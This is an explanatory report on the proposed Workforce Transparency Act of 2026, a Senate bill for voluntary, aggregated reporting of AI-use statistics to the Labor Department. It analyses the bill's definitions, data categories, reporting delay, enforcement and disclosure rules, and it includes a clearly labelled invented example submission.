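# The Workforce Transparency Act of 2026: a US Senate bill to collect data on AI use at work

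## What the bill proposes and what federal data lack

The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476) is a US Senate bill to collect statistics on how people use artificial intelligence and make them available for the study of work. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it on 30 April 2026, and it went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Companies that provide AI systems, and businesses or public bodies that use such systems under negotiated contracts, could voluntarily send the Department of Labor aggregated data on AI use, meaning counts or shares combined across many users. The department would merge the data, publish the result in a public online database, and report to Congress once a year. The bill is not law, so no company reports data under it.

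The bill's sponsors promised data that would help researchers, businesses and governments understand how AI is changing employment (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers*, 2026). The data the bill lists describe the use of AI, which is separate from employment and easier to measure.

### From a conversation to a published figure

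Suppose a bookkeeper in Columbus, Ohio, asks a chatbot to translate a supplier's email into English. The company that runs the chatbot has a record of the exchange and, if it has chosen to take part in the programme, sorts it into a broad task category, here translation. The Secretary of Labor would set these categories by regulation. The company then adds the exchange to the total for its category, which it may break down by state or metropolitan area, users' age range and period. The resulting statistics omit the email and the identities of the bookkeeper and employer, because the bill covers only statistics that do not reasonably permit anyone to identify a person, a household or an employer.

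A company may submit only information that is at least 91 days old, so data from a conversation on 1 March could reach the department on 31 May at the earliest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Labor Department's statistical agency, would run the programme in coordination with the Census Bureau. It would combine the company's table with those from other companies, remove anything that reveals which company sent which data, and publish the combined figures. The database might then show, for example, what percentage of AI interactions in Ohio in the first quarter were for translation.

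The bookkeeper's request is counted once in that percentage. A reader couldn't tell that a bookkeeper made it, whether the employer used to pay a translator, or, unless the department's categories distinguish this, whether the request had anything to do with work. The request wouldn't be counted at all if the bookkeeper's firm used the chatbot under a contract that rules out such disclosure.

### Tasks, exposure, use and effect

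A task is a piece of work, such as translating an email or reconciling an account. An occupation is a set of tasks that usually goes with a job title. The Labor Department sponsors O*NET, a database of more than 900 occupational profiles, and researchers have used its task descriptions to estimate which occupations AI might reach. These estimates measure AI exposure, which is how far AI could perform or assist with an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone has tried it. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026), a review for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, reports that O*NET's average sample is only 71 observations and that some of the data date back to 2006.

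The bill would count AI use, and existing federal estimates of it differ depending on whether firms or workers are surveyed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, because large firms use AI more. When the Bureau surveyed workers in March 2026, about 55% said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks, according to its report *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The two surveys differ in wording and date, so the comparison needs some caution, but the gap suggests that many people use AI at firms that report not using it.

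An employment effect is a change in jobs, hours or pay that would not have happened without AI. To claim one is to make an attribution, a judgement that AI and not some other cause lies behind the change. The Census Bureau has tried asking businesses outright how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months, and Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, sets out the results of both attempts:

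| Survey period | Employment increased | Employment decreased | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

Measured AI use more than tripled between the two rounds, from about 5% of firms to about 18%, though part of that rise came from a broader survey question. The reported effect on headcount did not rise with it. Tabarrok, whose post is subtitled "So Far, So Good", finds this reassuring. The results do show that AI use can grow without a larger reported effect on headcount, but they are weaker evidence that AI has not affected employment. The survey counts businesses rather than jobs, and a business that cut staff because a competitor had adopted AI would not report those cuts.

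### What the federal surveys measure

The closest thing to an official count of AI use is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Its panel has 1.2 million businesses. Each round goes to 200,000 of them, so each business is surveyed once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

In September 2023, the Bureau began asking whether businesses had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and 3.7% said yes. By late 2025 the share was about 10%. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, including marketing, personnel work and simple tasks like drafting emails, and the measured share jumped to more than 17%. It changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, following Executive Order 14434, which renamed the technology. The Bureau now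 asks whether, over the past two weeks, a business did "use Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", still "in any of its business functions", and gives examples such as data analysis, customer service agents and forecasting.

Under this wording, 25.0% of US employer businesses answered yes for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to Census figures tabulated in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share was 24.6% in the last round under the old name and 24.2% in the first under the new one, so the renaming has hardly affected the yes answers. It may have increased the share of businesses that are unsure whether they use AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts that share at 13.9%, higher than before the change, though nobody has established that the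 new name is the reason.

The 3.7% reported for 2023 and the 25.0% reported for 2026 come from differently worded questions, so the difference between them is not a growth rate. Figures from the eleven months when the second wording was in use are comparable, and they show the share rising from 17.3% to 24.6%. Use also varies widely by business size and sector. Willison's six-round average for businesses with at least 250 employees was 40.7% in early October. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at 39.7% in information and around 14% in retail as of early May.

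BTOS also includes a question on whether the business expects to use AI in the next six months. The responses have predicted adoption with some accuracy. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption had roughly reached that level, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026).

The recurring question captures almost nothing about how a business uses AI. A firm where one manager recently tried a chatbot and a firm that has handed its customer service to AI both answer yes. Beech criticises the survey for this. The criticism holds for the recurring question but less so for the supplement that the Bureau attached to the survey from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The supplement covered 15 business functions, training, changes in workflow, and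 reasons for not using AI. But supplements are occasional, and the previous one had run two years earlier.

The Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, the source of the 55% figure, includes questions for workers about AI. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026) lists the most common uses: 37% searched for information or technical help, 32% wrote or drafted text, and 31% interpreted, translated or summarised. These uses are close to the categories the bill names, such as writing, coding and translation. Among those who had used AI at work in the previous week, 31% said it had saved them one to two hours and a quarter said less than an hour. The government therefore already has a rough version of the bill's central statistic, though it relies on workers' memories rather than AI companies' logs. Its weakness is that results take months to come out. The U.S. Census Bureau's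 *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) shows that answers from about 30,000 households in June 2025 were released in April 2026, ten months later. The March 2026 answers came out in August.

Most of what the government knows about jobs comes from other sources, few of which include anything about AI. The table below draws on Beech and on *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank.

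| Source | What it measures | How often | What it misses about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | Employment and unemployment in about 60,000 households, with occupation and age | Monthly | Whether workers use AI; trends in small occupations |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Openings, hires and separations by industry, region and state | Monthly | Which occupations gain or lose; any role for AI |
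| BLS employment projections | Expected growth or decline of occupations over ten years | Yearly | The pace and timing of change as it happens |
| Annual Business Survey | Business conditions, with some questions on AI adoption | Yearly | A steady trend, because the questions change between rounds |
| Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) | Individual workers' employers and earnings over time | Quarterly, four to six months late | Occupation; whether the employer uses AI |

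The unemployment rate comes from the CPS and counts people who have no job and have looked for one in the past month. Someone who stops looking after a layoff is no longer counted, whatever caused the layoff. ARI's *Letter Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025) reports that the survey's response rates fell significantly over the past decade and that its sample last grew in 2001, from 50,000 to 60,000. JOLTS samples roughly 16,000 establishments, according to Beech, and FAI estimates that only 7,000 to 8,000 complete the survey in a given month.

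A more basic problem is that the Census Bureau has not linked its BTOS answers, which show which firms use AI, to its LEHD records, which show whom firms employ and what they pay. Researchers therefore cannot compare how payrolls later changed at businesses that said in 2024 that they used AI and at those that said they did not. Linked data would still not establish cause because, as FAI points out, firms may adopt AI while they are expanding or restructuring for other reasons. But it would be a far better starting point than two separate percentages. Beech concludes that current federal data cannot show conclusively whether or how AI is changing the labour market.

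The questionnaires changed little during 2026. The BTOS supplement ran into February, and the household pulse survey included AI questions in March, though it had already covered AI use in June 2025. AI questions for the CPS and JOLTS were still proposals in June, when FAI published draft wording for the CPS. Beech's August inventory lists only BTOS and the Annual Business Survey as federal surveys of AI adoption by firms. The Labor Department has announced an AI Workforce Research Hub to produce recurring analysis of adoption, displacement and wages.

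### The senators' letter of March 2026

On 6 March 2026, eight weeks before the bill appeared, Warner and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to the heads of the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau, urging them to fix their surveys. Republicans Jim Banks, Mike Rounds and Todd Young also signed the letter, as did Democrats Maggie Hassan, John Hickenlooper, Tim Kaine and Mark Kelly, but Budd did not.

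The senators' letter, published by Sen. Mark Warner's office in *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI's Impact* (2026), credits the agencies with first steps. BLS had begun to build AI into its employment projections and had published case studies of occupations, and the Census Bureau had added AI questions to its two business surveys. But the senators wrote that federal data on AI lag significantly behind labour market data from outside government. They did not name a private source that does better. Their complaint is credible on speed and detail, but private sources are worse on comparability. Beech observes that company surveys of AI adoption differ in method, sample and definition, and may reflect the interests of the companies that run them.

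The senators wanted the CPS to include supplements on AI, with questions about specific tasks. They wanted JOLTS to collect the occupations and wages of people whom employers hire and of people who leave, as well as the number of hires, job postings and layoffs directly related to the business's use of AI. Employers would have to decide which ones were. The senators also wanted BLS to add a new cohort of young Americans to the National Longitudinal Surveys, which follow the same people for decades, and to ask them about AI from the start. BLS plans to begin collecting data from such a cohort in 2027 and was already designing the questionnaire by June 2026, so this request, unlike the other two, had a deadline.

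The senators cited as authority the explanatory statement that accompanied the Labor Department's 2026 appropriations, enacted within Public Law 119-75. The passage they quote "encourages" BLS to study how AI affects the economy, and mentions both the jobs it eliminates and the jobs it creates. The senators called this a directive, but the wording is weaker than that, and the passage does not specify a survey or a date.

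In the letter, the senators anticipated part of the bill by asking the agencies to work with "non-public entities" on additional public statistics. S. 4476 would create a permanent channel for one kind of private data. It would not add questions to existing surveys, which other proposals in Congress would do.

### The bill's findings and purposes

Like many bills, S. 4476 opens with findings, statements of fact that the sponsors ask Congress to adopt. The first of the six is that workers, employers and consumers already use AI widely. The third is that AI raises productivity by speeding up routine mental work and may create new kinds of job, as earlier technologies did; the drafters invoke research here but cite none. The fourth is that policymakers, workers, educators and employers lack timely and standardised information on how people use AI and on how that use affects productivity, skills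 and "workforce outcomes". The drafters use the last two to justify the bill's remedy, stating that aggregated data can improve training, education policy and economic planning without exposing individuals or trade secrets, and that a federal framework can set one national baseline, reduce fragmentation among the states and put AI providers on an equal footing.

In the second and most important finding, the sponsors state that AI's most immediate effects on the labour market are occurring "at the task, skill, and workflow level", and not through the elimination of whole occupations. The bill does not demonstrate this premise, but its design fits it closely. If AI is mainly rearranging what people do within their jobs, then counting AI interactions by task is a sensible first step. However, the premise leaves out employers that keep an occupation but hire fewer beginners into it or don't replace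 people who leave. This does not contradict the finding, because the occupation survives, and the task counts could look the same as those at a firm that was taking on staff.

The second and third findings are also hard to reconcile with the fourth. If nobody has timely, standardised information on how AI affects workforce outcomes, it is hard to see how Congress could be confident about where those effects are falling. The sponsors also differ in emphasis. In the April announcement, Budd spoke of new data on "the expansion of productivity", while Warner spoke of preparing people for a changing labour market.

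The bill states four purposes, which follow from its findings: to create a federal framework for sharing de-identified data; to improve the evidence for policy; to protect privacy, business secrets and competition; and to promote public trust. For better evidence, the bill relies on improved federal labour statistics as well as companies' submissions. Its main provision for improving those statistics is a working group, led by BLS, on publishing labour market data that combine age with occupation. The stated aim is to understand how AI affects entry-level workers, whom a count of tasks would be most likely to miss.

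## Who could submit data, what it would cover and on what terms

An organisation could take part as a covered AI system provider or as an enterprise customer. The U.S. Senate text of the bill defines a provider as a person that "develops, deploys, or makes available" a covered AI system. An enterprise customer is a business, government body or institution that uses such a system under a negotiated contract on data use, confidentiality or disclosure. Either kind of organisation becomes a participating entity if it chooses to send data. Both roles depend on the definition of "covered AI system", which excludes much of the AI that people use at work.

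### Which AI systems the bill covers

The bill takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which includes almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. Spam filters and chatbots both meet that definition. But S. 4476 covers only systems that are made available to consumers or businesses and don't fall under any of three exclusions.

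One exclusion covers a tool that a person has "designed and marketed" mainly for that person's own internal business use. The wording is odd because companies seldom market tools to themselves, and a company that keeps a tool to itself has arguably not made it available to anyone in the first place. The exclusion may matter more for a company that builds a tool for its own staff and also lets a few partners use it. It does not apply to workplace software that one company sells to another; if it did, the bill would not cover most of the AI that employers buy. For example, if a software company sells an office assistant to banks, the assistant is still covered because the banks use it internally but the seller does not.

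The bill also excludes systems "used solely for academic or non-commercial research." This exclusion depends on how people use a system, not on what its makers intended. A model that a university laboratory runs only for experiments is excluded, but a commercial chatbot used by the same laboratory is still covered because other customers use it for other purposes.

The remaining exclusion covers systems with a narrow, discrete technical function and no general-purpose capabilities, such as a camera system that reads licence plates. It could also exclude software that directly affects jobs, such as programs that match invoices to orders or schedule warehouse shifts. The bill does not define "general-purpose capabilities", and some products are hard to classify. For example, a medical dictation tool may run on a general language model but only let doctors dictate notes. The tool is narrow if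 the test applies to the product, but probably not if it applies to the underlying model. Either way, the database would mostly describe chatbots and general assistants, and it might omit a company that automated its accounts department with specialised software.

Systems that a contractor supplies only to government agencies also seem to fall outside the bill, because agencies are neither consumers nor businesses. An agency can still be an enterprise customer if it uses a product on general sale.

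### Four organisations under the definitions

A company that runs a public chatbot is a provider because it develops a covered system and makes it available. It may submit data on all its users except where a contract or a privacy rule prevents it.

A bank is an enterprise customer if it has negotiated a contract with the chatbot company that covers what happens to the bank's data. Although it builds no AI, the bank may submit figures on its own employees' use, provided the figures can be presented without identifying the bank. If the contract allows both parties to report, the bank and the chatbot company could each report the same exchange to the Labor Department, and the bill has no rule on duplicates.

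A ten-person accounting firm that accepts the chatbot company's standard terms online is not an enterprise customer, because it has not negotiated a contract, so it cannot submit data in that role. Its exchanges with the chatbot may still reach the database as part of the chatbot company's totals. Firms that negotiate the price but accept the standard data terms are harder to classify. The bill requires a negotiated contract "governing data use, confidentiality, or disclosure", but it is unclear whether those particular terms must have been negotiated.

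A law firm that trains its own model for its own lawyers has no covered system, so the data would not include their use of it. If the firm instead puts its own interface on a commercial model licensed under a negotiated contract, the model is covered and the firm is an enterprise customer, though the lawyers might not notice any difference between the two tools. Similarly, the data could include AI company employees' use of a released model, but not their use of one the company has not yet released, because no outside consumer or business can get it.

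### Could "deploys" turn an employer into a provider?

The bill does not define "deploys". In ordinary business English, a firm that gives its employees a chatbot has deployed it. The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" in much the same sense, for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If the bill's term has this meaning, the accounting firm would instead be a provider, as would nearly every employer with a chatbot account.

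The rest of the bill makes it hard to accept that an employer becomes a provider by using a chatbot. If it did, the drafters would not have needed a separate class of enterprise customers, least of all one limited to organisations with negotiated contracts. They also write in the findings of "a level playing field" among providers, which fits companies that compete to sell AI much better than every business that buys it. "Deploy" can have a narrower meaning that still adds something to the definition. For example, a retailer that puts another company's model behind its website's help desk has not developed the model, but has deployed it for its own customers.

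The narrower meaning is more convincing, and the Labor Department could confirm it by regulation. Even the wider reading would not require any employer to report, so the choice matters less than it would in a bill that imposed duties. The wider reading would let small firms volunteer data that they otherwise could not, and those that did would be subject to the bill's rule against misrepresentation.

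### Data on task, place, age and time

Section 4 of the bill lists four kinds of data, all of which a participating entity may submit "as reasonably feasible":

- **Task:** the distribution of interactions across broad categories. The bill's examples are writing, coding, research, analysis, translation and job-related assistance.
- **Place:** the same distribution by state, metropolitan area or comparable unit.
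- **Age:** the same distribution by adult age range.
- **Time:** changes in the pattern of use for each task category.

Every figure on the list is therefore based on a count of interactions by task. The list does not include tables that combine place with age, so the data would not show what young adults in Ohio use AI for.

The bill does not define an interaction either, and the choice of unit could change the results a great deal. Suppose a chatbot's users hold ten conversations about coding, each with 20 messages, and 30 about translation, each with two. Coding makes up 25% of the conversations but 77% of the messages. The problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that works on a program for six hours might count as one interaction or as thousands, depending on the definition used.

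The example categories also overlap. A nurse's request for a chatbot to draft a shift report fits both writing and "job-related assistance", and the latter could also mean help with finding a job. The department could solve these ordinary classification problems, but if two companies solved them differently, their tables would not be comparable.

The text of the bill lists only interactions in the geographic data, not users. *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section*, a summary from Sen. Warner's office, describes these data as covering "AI uses and users", and both senators' announcements repeat the phrase. Under the bill's text, one employee who consults a chatbot 300 times in a month would add as much to a state's figures as 300 employees who each consult it once. A company could volunteer its number of users, but it could also follow the list exactly without reporting that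 number.

The age data may be the least complete. The list covers only adults, while official employment statistics start at 16. Companies can also report users' ages only if they know them. A chatbot company may have asked consumers for a date of birth, but an employer's account might hold little more than work email addresses. The drafters seem to have expected this difficulty, because they repeat "as reasonably feasible" for the age data and add a privacy condition.

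### An invented submission

Suppose the bill has become law and Larkspur, an invented chatbot company, makes its first submission on 30 June 2028. The table shows part of that submission, using the bill's example categories and one more for everything else. All the numbers are made up.

| Task category | US, first quarter 2027 | US, first quarter 2028 | Ohio, first quarter 2028 | US, ages 18 to 24, first quarter 2028 |
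|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30% | 26% | 28% | 24% |
| Coding | 14% | 20% | 13% | 22% |
| Research | 20% | 20% | 21% | 24% |
| Analysis | 10% | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| Translation | 8% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Job-related assistance | 6% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 12% | 9% | 13% | 6% |
| Total interactions | 30 million | 40 million | 1.2 million | 8 million |

Translation accounts for 6% of Ohio's 1.2 million interactions, or 72,000. If the bookkeeper in Columbus used Larkspur's chatbot to translate the supplier's email in that quarter, that interaction is included in the 72,000.

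Section 4 lists distributions, which Larkspur could reasonably take to mean percentages alone, without the totals in the bottom row. A reader with only the percentages would see translation fall from 8% to 7% in a year and might conclude that people were using AI less for translation. With the totals, the same reader can work out that translation requests rose from 2.4 million to 2.8 million, and that their share fell only because other uses grew faster.

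Coding interactions nearly doubled, from 4.2 million to 8 million. Professional programmers may have used the chatbot more, students may have started using it, or Larkspur may have taken customers from a rival. The table doesn't show which of these happened, or whether a software company kept all its programmers or dismissed a fifth of them and gave the rest better tools.

### What the list leaves out

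The four categories do not include occupation, industry, hires, layoffs or wages. The lack of occupation data is a problem even if the sponsors are right that AI is mainly changing tasks within jobs. To see how accountants' work is changing, a researcher needs to know which interactions came from accountants.

At a Senate employment subcommittee hearing on 29 July 2026, where senators promoted a different data bill, witnesses asked for much of this missing information. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank wanted employers to add occupations to the wage records they already file, "so we can see which specific jobs are growing or shrinking". She also wanted the government to link businesses' survey answers on AI to their actual hiring and wages. Several witnesses shared the premise of S. 4476. Ken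 Clark, who runs the workforce group EmployIndy, said AI is "reshaping far more jobs than it's replacing". But Palagashvili said that for young workers in the fields most exposed to AI, current evidence points more to reduced hiring than to layoffs, and that part of this decline may predate the major generative AI models.

The list is open-ended. It is introduced by the word "including", and the bill's definition of aggregated workforce transparency data restricts what the statistics may reveal without limiting their subject. If Larkspur could estimate its users' occupations, it could offer that table too. But the bill does not tell the Labor Department to ask for one, and the provision that mentions occupation, on the working group on age and occupation, concerns the government's own labour market data.

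Data on hires, layoffs and wages are harder to obtain this way, because AI companies know what people type into their products but do not have their customers' payroll records. A bank that took part as an enterprise customer would have its own payroll records, but the bill's ban on employer-specific performance data might exclude them. The omissions are partly a result of whom the sponsors chose to ask, and employment data would have to come from another source.

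### The 91-day delay and the two-year history

The bill would not supply real-time data, although Sen. Budd said in *Budd, Warner Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact* (2026), from his office, that policymakers must be "equipped with real-time data" on how new technologies change what employees do. Because submitted information must be at least 91 days old, Larkspur could not send its figures for January to March before 30 June, when a conversation from 1 January would be about six months old. The department would still have to combine the figures with other companies' data, and the bill sets no deadline for that.

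Some existing federal data, such as the household pulse survey, are slower, while the Census Bureau's business survey is much faster. Warner has also backed a tighter timetable in another bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which he and Hawley proposed in November 2025. It would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs every quarter, according to the outline published by Sen. Warner's office (2025). Under the draft that CIO Dive described, they would have 30 days from the end of the quarter, so figures for January to March would be due by 30 April, two months before Larkspur could send anything.

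The drafters do not explain the delay. The most likely reason is to protect competition, one of the bill's stated purposes, since a rival learns less from three-month-old figures than from last week's. The delay does little harm to the study of slow changes, such as a shift in the mix of tasks over two years. It would be a serious fault in a system meant to detect a sudden wave of layoffs, but these data would not record layoffs.

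A company's first submission may also include older data, from the two years before the date on which it "first elects" to submit. This could be one of the more useful provisions, because researchers would get a trend at once. How much of the two years a company can use depends on how long it waits between electing and submitting. If Larkspur does both on 30 June 2028, the 91-day rule cuts off the last three months and leaves seven complete quarters. If it elects on 1 April and submits on 30 June, it can send all eight. The text allows this, though the department might well reject so literal a reading.

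The history is optional, and a company can only send what it has kept. It also covers no period before people used AI at work. The Census Bureau was already counting business use in September 2023, almost three years before the earliest quarter Larkspur could report.

A participating entity would continue to submit data "on a regular cadence moving forward" after its first submission, according to the section-by-section summary from Warner's office. The bill contains no such requirement. Its provision on reporting windows sets how old the information must be, but not how often a company should report or whether it should report again. The department could invite submissions every quarter, and Larkspur could send one table, get some good publicity and stop. A published trend might then change because a large company had left, even if nobody's use of AI had changed.

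### No duty to report

Submitting data would be voluntary. Under Section 4, a participating entity "may" submit data, and a separate clause states that the bill cannot be read to require a provider or an enterprise customer to do so. A company that has submitted data once would not have to continue.

Submitting data under S. 4476 would be voluntary, though the bill is easily mistaken for a mandate. Sen. Mark Warner's office announced that the Labor Department "will collect data on AI usage", which sounds compulsory, but the same announcement describes the process as elective. Warner also backs the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which adds to the confusion because it too would send data to the Labor Department, but through compulsory reports. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* described the terms of S. 4476 correctly, including a company's right to decline.

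Section 7 protects that right by forbidding federal agencies to draw an "adverse inference" against a provider or enterprise customer that does not submit data, meaning they may not conclude that it must have something to hide. A regulator investigating an AI company, for example, could not treat the company's decision not to submit data as a sign that its product was destroying jobs.

The protection restricts only federal agencies. State governments, investors, trade unions and journalists could still draw their own conclusions, and their opinions may put more pressure on a well-known AI company than federal agencies would. The bill also doesn't prevent an agency from praising companies that take part. It is less clear whether an agency could favour those companies when awarding contracts, because this could be seen as penalising the others.

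Warner's office words the rule more broadly in its summary, as a ban on adverse inferences based on a company's "participation in the reporting process". This suggests protection for companies that submit data as well as those that decline. Section 7 itself covers only those that decline, and the bill has no matching rule about the information companies submit.

### Enforcement

The bill's only enforcement provision concerns false data. If the Secretary of Labor determines that a participating entity knowingly and willfully misrepresented the data it submitted, the Secretary may ask a court for an injunction, such as an order to withdraw or correct a false table. The bill provides for no fines or damages. A separate federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, and S. 4476 does not displace it.

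The "knowing and willful" standard is hard to meet. It excludes honest mistakes and careless ones, such as using a faulty program that sorts half of a company's coding requests into "research". It probably also excludes selective reporting. If Larkspur submitted accurate figures for the quarters that made it look good and skipped the others, it would not have misrepresented any of the data it submitted.

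The larger difficulty is detection, because the bill gives the department no power to inspect a company's logs or audit its methods and does not require companies to keep the records behind their tables. Officials could compare Larkspur's figures with those of its competitors or with survey results and ask about anything strange, but the bill would not oblige Larkspur to answer. Participation is voluntary, so stronger powers would probably have kept some companies away. The sponsors chose terms that make it easy to take part, so the department would have to accept most of the data on trust.

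## Limits on disclosure and protection of identities

Section 5 of the bill lists the information that a company may not submit if it chooses to take part. Some of these limits depend on the company's own written promises.

The Senate bill bars personal data, including anything that someone could reasonably link to an individual. Data without names can still identify a person. For example, if only one person in a small metropolitan area used the chatbot for coding, the area's coding count would describe that person.

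The bill also bars "employer-specific, customer-specific, or individual-specific performance data" but doesn't define "performance". The ban would clearly cover a table of how quickly one bank's clerks answer complaints with AI's help, but probably not an average across 200 banks.

Trade secrets, source code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are also off limits. Counting interactions requires none of these, but the counts themselves may be commercially sensitive. For example, rivals of Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, would like to know that a fifth of its traffic is coding. The bill leaves open whether such a figure could be a trade secret.

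### Contracts and company policies

A participating entity may not submit anything that its contracts forbid it to disclose, and the bill expressly leaves those contracts in force. This rule also covers promises not to aggregate data. If Larkspur has promised a hospital not to combine the hospital's data with anyone else's, it must leave that data out of even a national total.

The bar also covers information that a company "otherwise commits to protecting from disclosure in policies or representations". A company writes its own privacy policy and can usually change it without anyone else's agreement, so it has some control over what the bill lets it send. The summary from Sen. Warner's office mentions contractual limits but not these commitments.

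Section 3 also limits what can be submitted, because its definition of aggregated workforce transparency data excludes "information that a covered AI system provider has contractually defined as confidential". This exclusion applies to every submission, including those from enterprise customers. If Larkspur's contract with a bank defined usage statistics as confidential, for example, the bank couldn't submit figures on its employees' use of the chatbot. A provider that stayed out of the programme could therefore use its contracts to keep its customers' data out as well.

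These promises are worth respecting because hospitals, banks and law firms rely on them when they put sensitive material into AI systems. If Congress let providers ignore such terms, some customers would use the products less or demand stricter contracts. Combined figures can also expose a large customer's plans. For example, a sudden rise in coding in a small city might point to its one big engineering firm. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised the bill for enabling "secure, voluntary sharing" of combined, anonymised data. The group would have found it much harder to support a bill that overrode its members' contracts.

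The cost is lower coverage, especially of AI use at work, because employers are the customers most likely to negotiate such contracts. In the invented submission, 8 million of Larkspur's 40 million interactions in the first quarter of 2028 were for coding. Suppose those totals had included customers whose contracts forbid any sharing:

| Source of interactions | All interactions | Coding interactions | Coding share |
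|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that Larkspur may report | 24 million | 2.4 million | 10% |
| Customers whose contracts forbid it | 16 million | 5.6 million | 35% |
| Total | 40 million | 8 million | 20% |

Larkspur could submit only the first row, so its reported coding share would be half the true share. The reported trend could also be misleading. If a software firm with 1 million coding interactions a quarter moved from standard accounts to a restrictive contract, Larkspur's reported coding interactions would fall from 2.4 million to 1.4 million, even though the firm's programmers were working as before.

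Larkspur could state that it had left out 40% of its interactions, which would show the size of this gap without breaking any promise to a particular customer. The bill doesn't require such a figure, which would be among the most useful numbers in the submission, but the Labor Department could ask for it in its reporting format.

### The exemption from the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. S. 4476 would exempt the data that companies submit. Researchers could see the combined figures in the public database but could not use FOIA to obtain Larkspur's own table.

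Researchers would therefore have trouble checking the published figures. If reported AI use for coding rose sharply in one quarter, they couldn't tell whether use had risen across the industry or one company had started counting debugging as coding instead of analysis. They also couldn't repeat the department's calculations. The exemption appears to cover only the data, so researchers could still request the department's correspondence with Larkspur about its methods. However, the department might withhold confidential business information under FOIA's general exemptions.

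The exemption may not cover data that identify a person or employer, which companies might most need it to protect. It applies to "aggregated workforce transparency data", which by definition identify neither. A table that did identify someone, sent by mistake, would arguably fall outside that definition. FOIA's general protections for privacy and business secrets would probably cover it instead.

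S. 4476 also has a technical flaw, because it cites section 552 as a whole rather than section 552(b)(3), which is FOIA's Exemption 3. That exemption covers records that another statute keeps secret. As the Justice Department explains in *Congress Passes Amendment to Exemption 3 of the FOIA*, any such statute enacted after 28 October 2009 must specifically cite section 552(b)(3).

Courts disagree about whether this kind of omission matters. The *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, from the Justice Department, describes a 2015 decision, *Long v. ICE*, in which a federal court refused to apply Exemption 3 to a 2014 statute that lacked the citation. Other courts have divided over a 2012 budget provision that restricts the release of gun-tracing records:

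- The Second Circuit let the government withhold the records. According to the Justice Department's summary of *Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund v. ATF* (2020), the court reasoned that Congress remained free to create an exemption without following its own earlier rule about citations.
- The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. USDOJ*, held that Exemption 3 did not apply. It treated the argument that one Congress cannot bind the next as waived.
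- The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. ATF* (2026), ruled for the government in January 2026.

Unlike the gun provision, S. 4476 names FOIA and plainly states an exemption. A court would probably enforce that exemption, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the paragraph number.

### Would CIPSEA apply?

BLS already protects survey answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), part of *Title 44* of the U.S. Code. The act covers information an agency acquires under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes. The agency must use the information only for statistics, and may not disclose it in identifiable form for any other purpose without the respondent's informed consent. An official who willfully breaks the rule can face up to five years in prison,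 a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics promises in its standard pledge, printed in *Confidentiality Pledge and Laws*, to use answers "for statistical purposes only". The protection covers organisations as well as people. A 2024 regulation from the Office of Management and Budget defines information as identifiable if someone could reasonably infer, even indirectly, whom it describes. It classes law enforcement, regulation and release under FOIA as nonstatistical uses, so the Bureau refuses FOIA requests for individual survey records. The Bureau argues that people and businesses might not answer voluntarily without an assurance of confidentiality.

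S. 4476 does not mention CIPSEA. BLS would run the programme, so it could offer companies its usual confidentiality pledge, and nearly everything the bill would require BLS to do with the data is statistical. Enforcement is the exception. If the Secretary of Labor used Larkspur's table to seek an injunction against the company, that would be a nonstatistical use.

The Secretary might not even have access to the table. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025), statistical agencies have sole authority to grant access to their confidential data, and their parent departments must support that authority.

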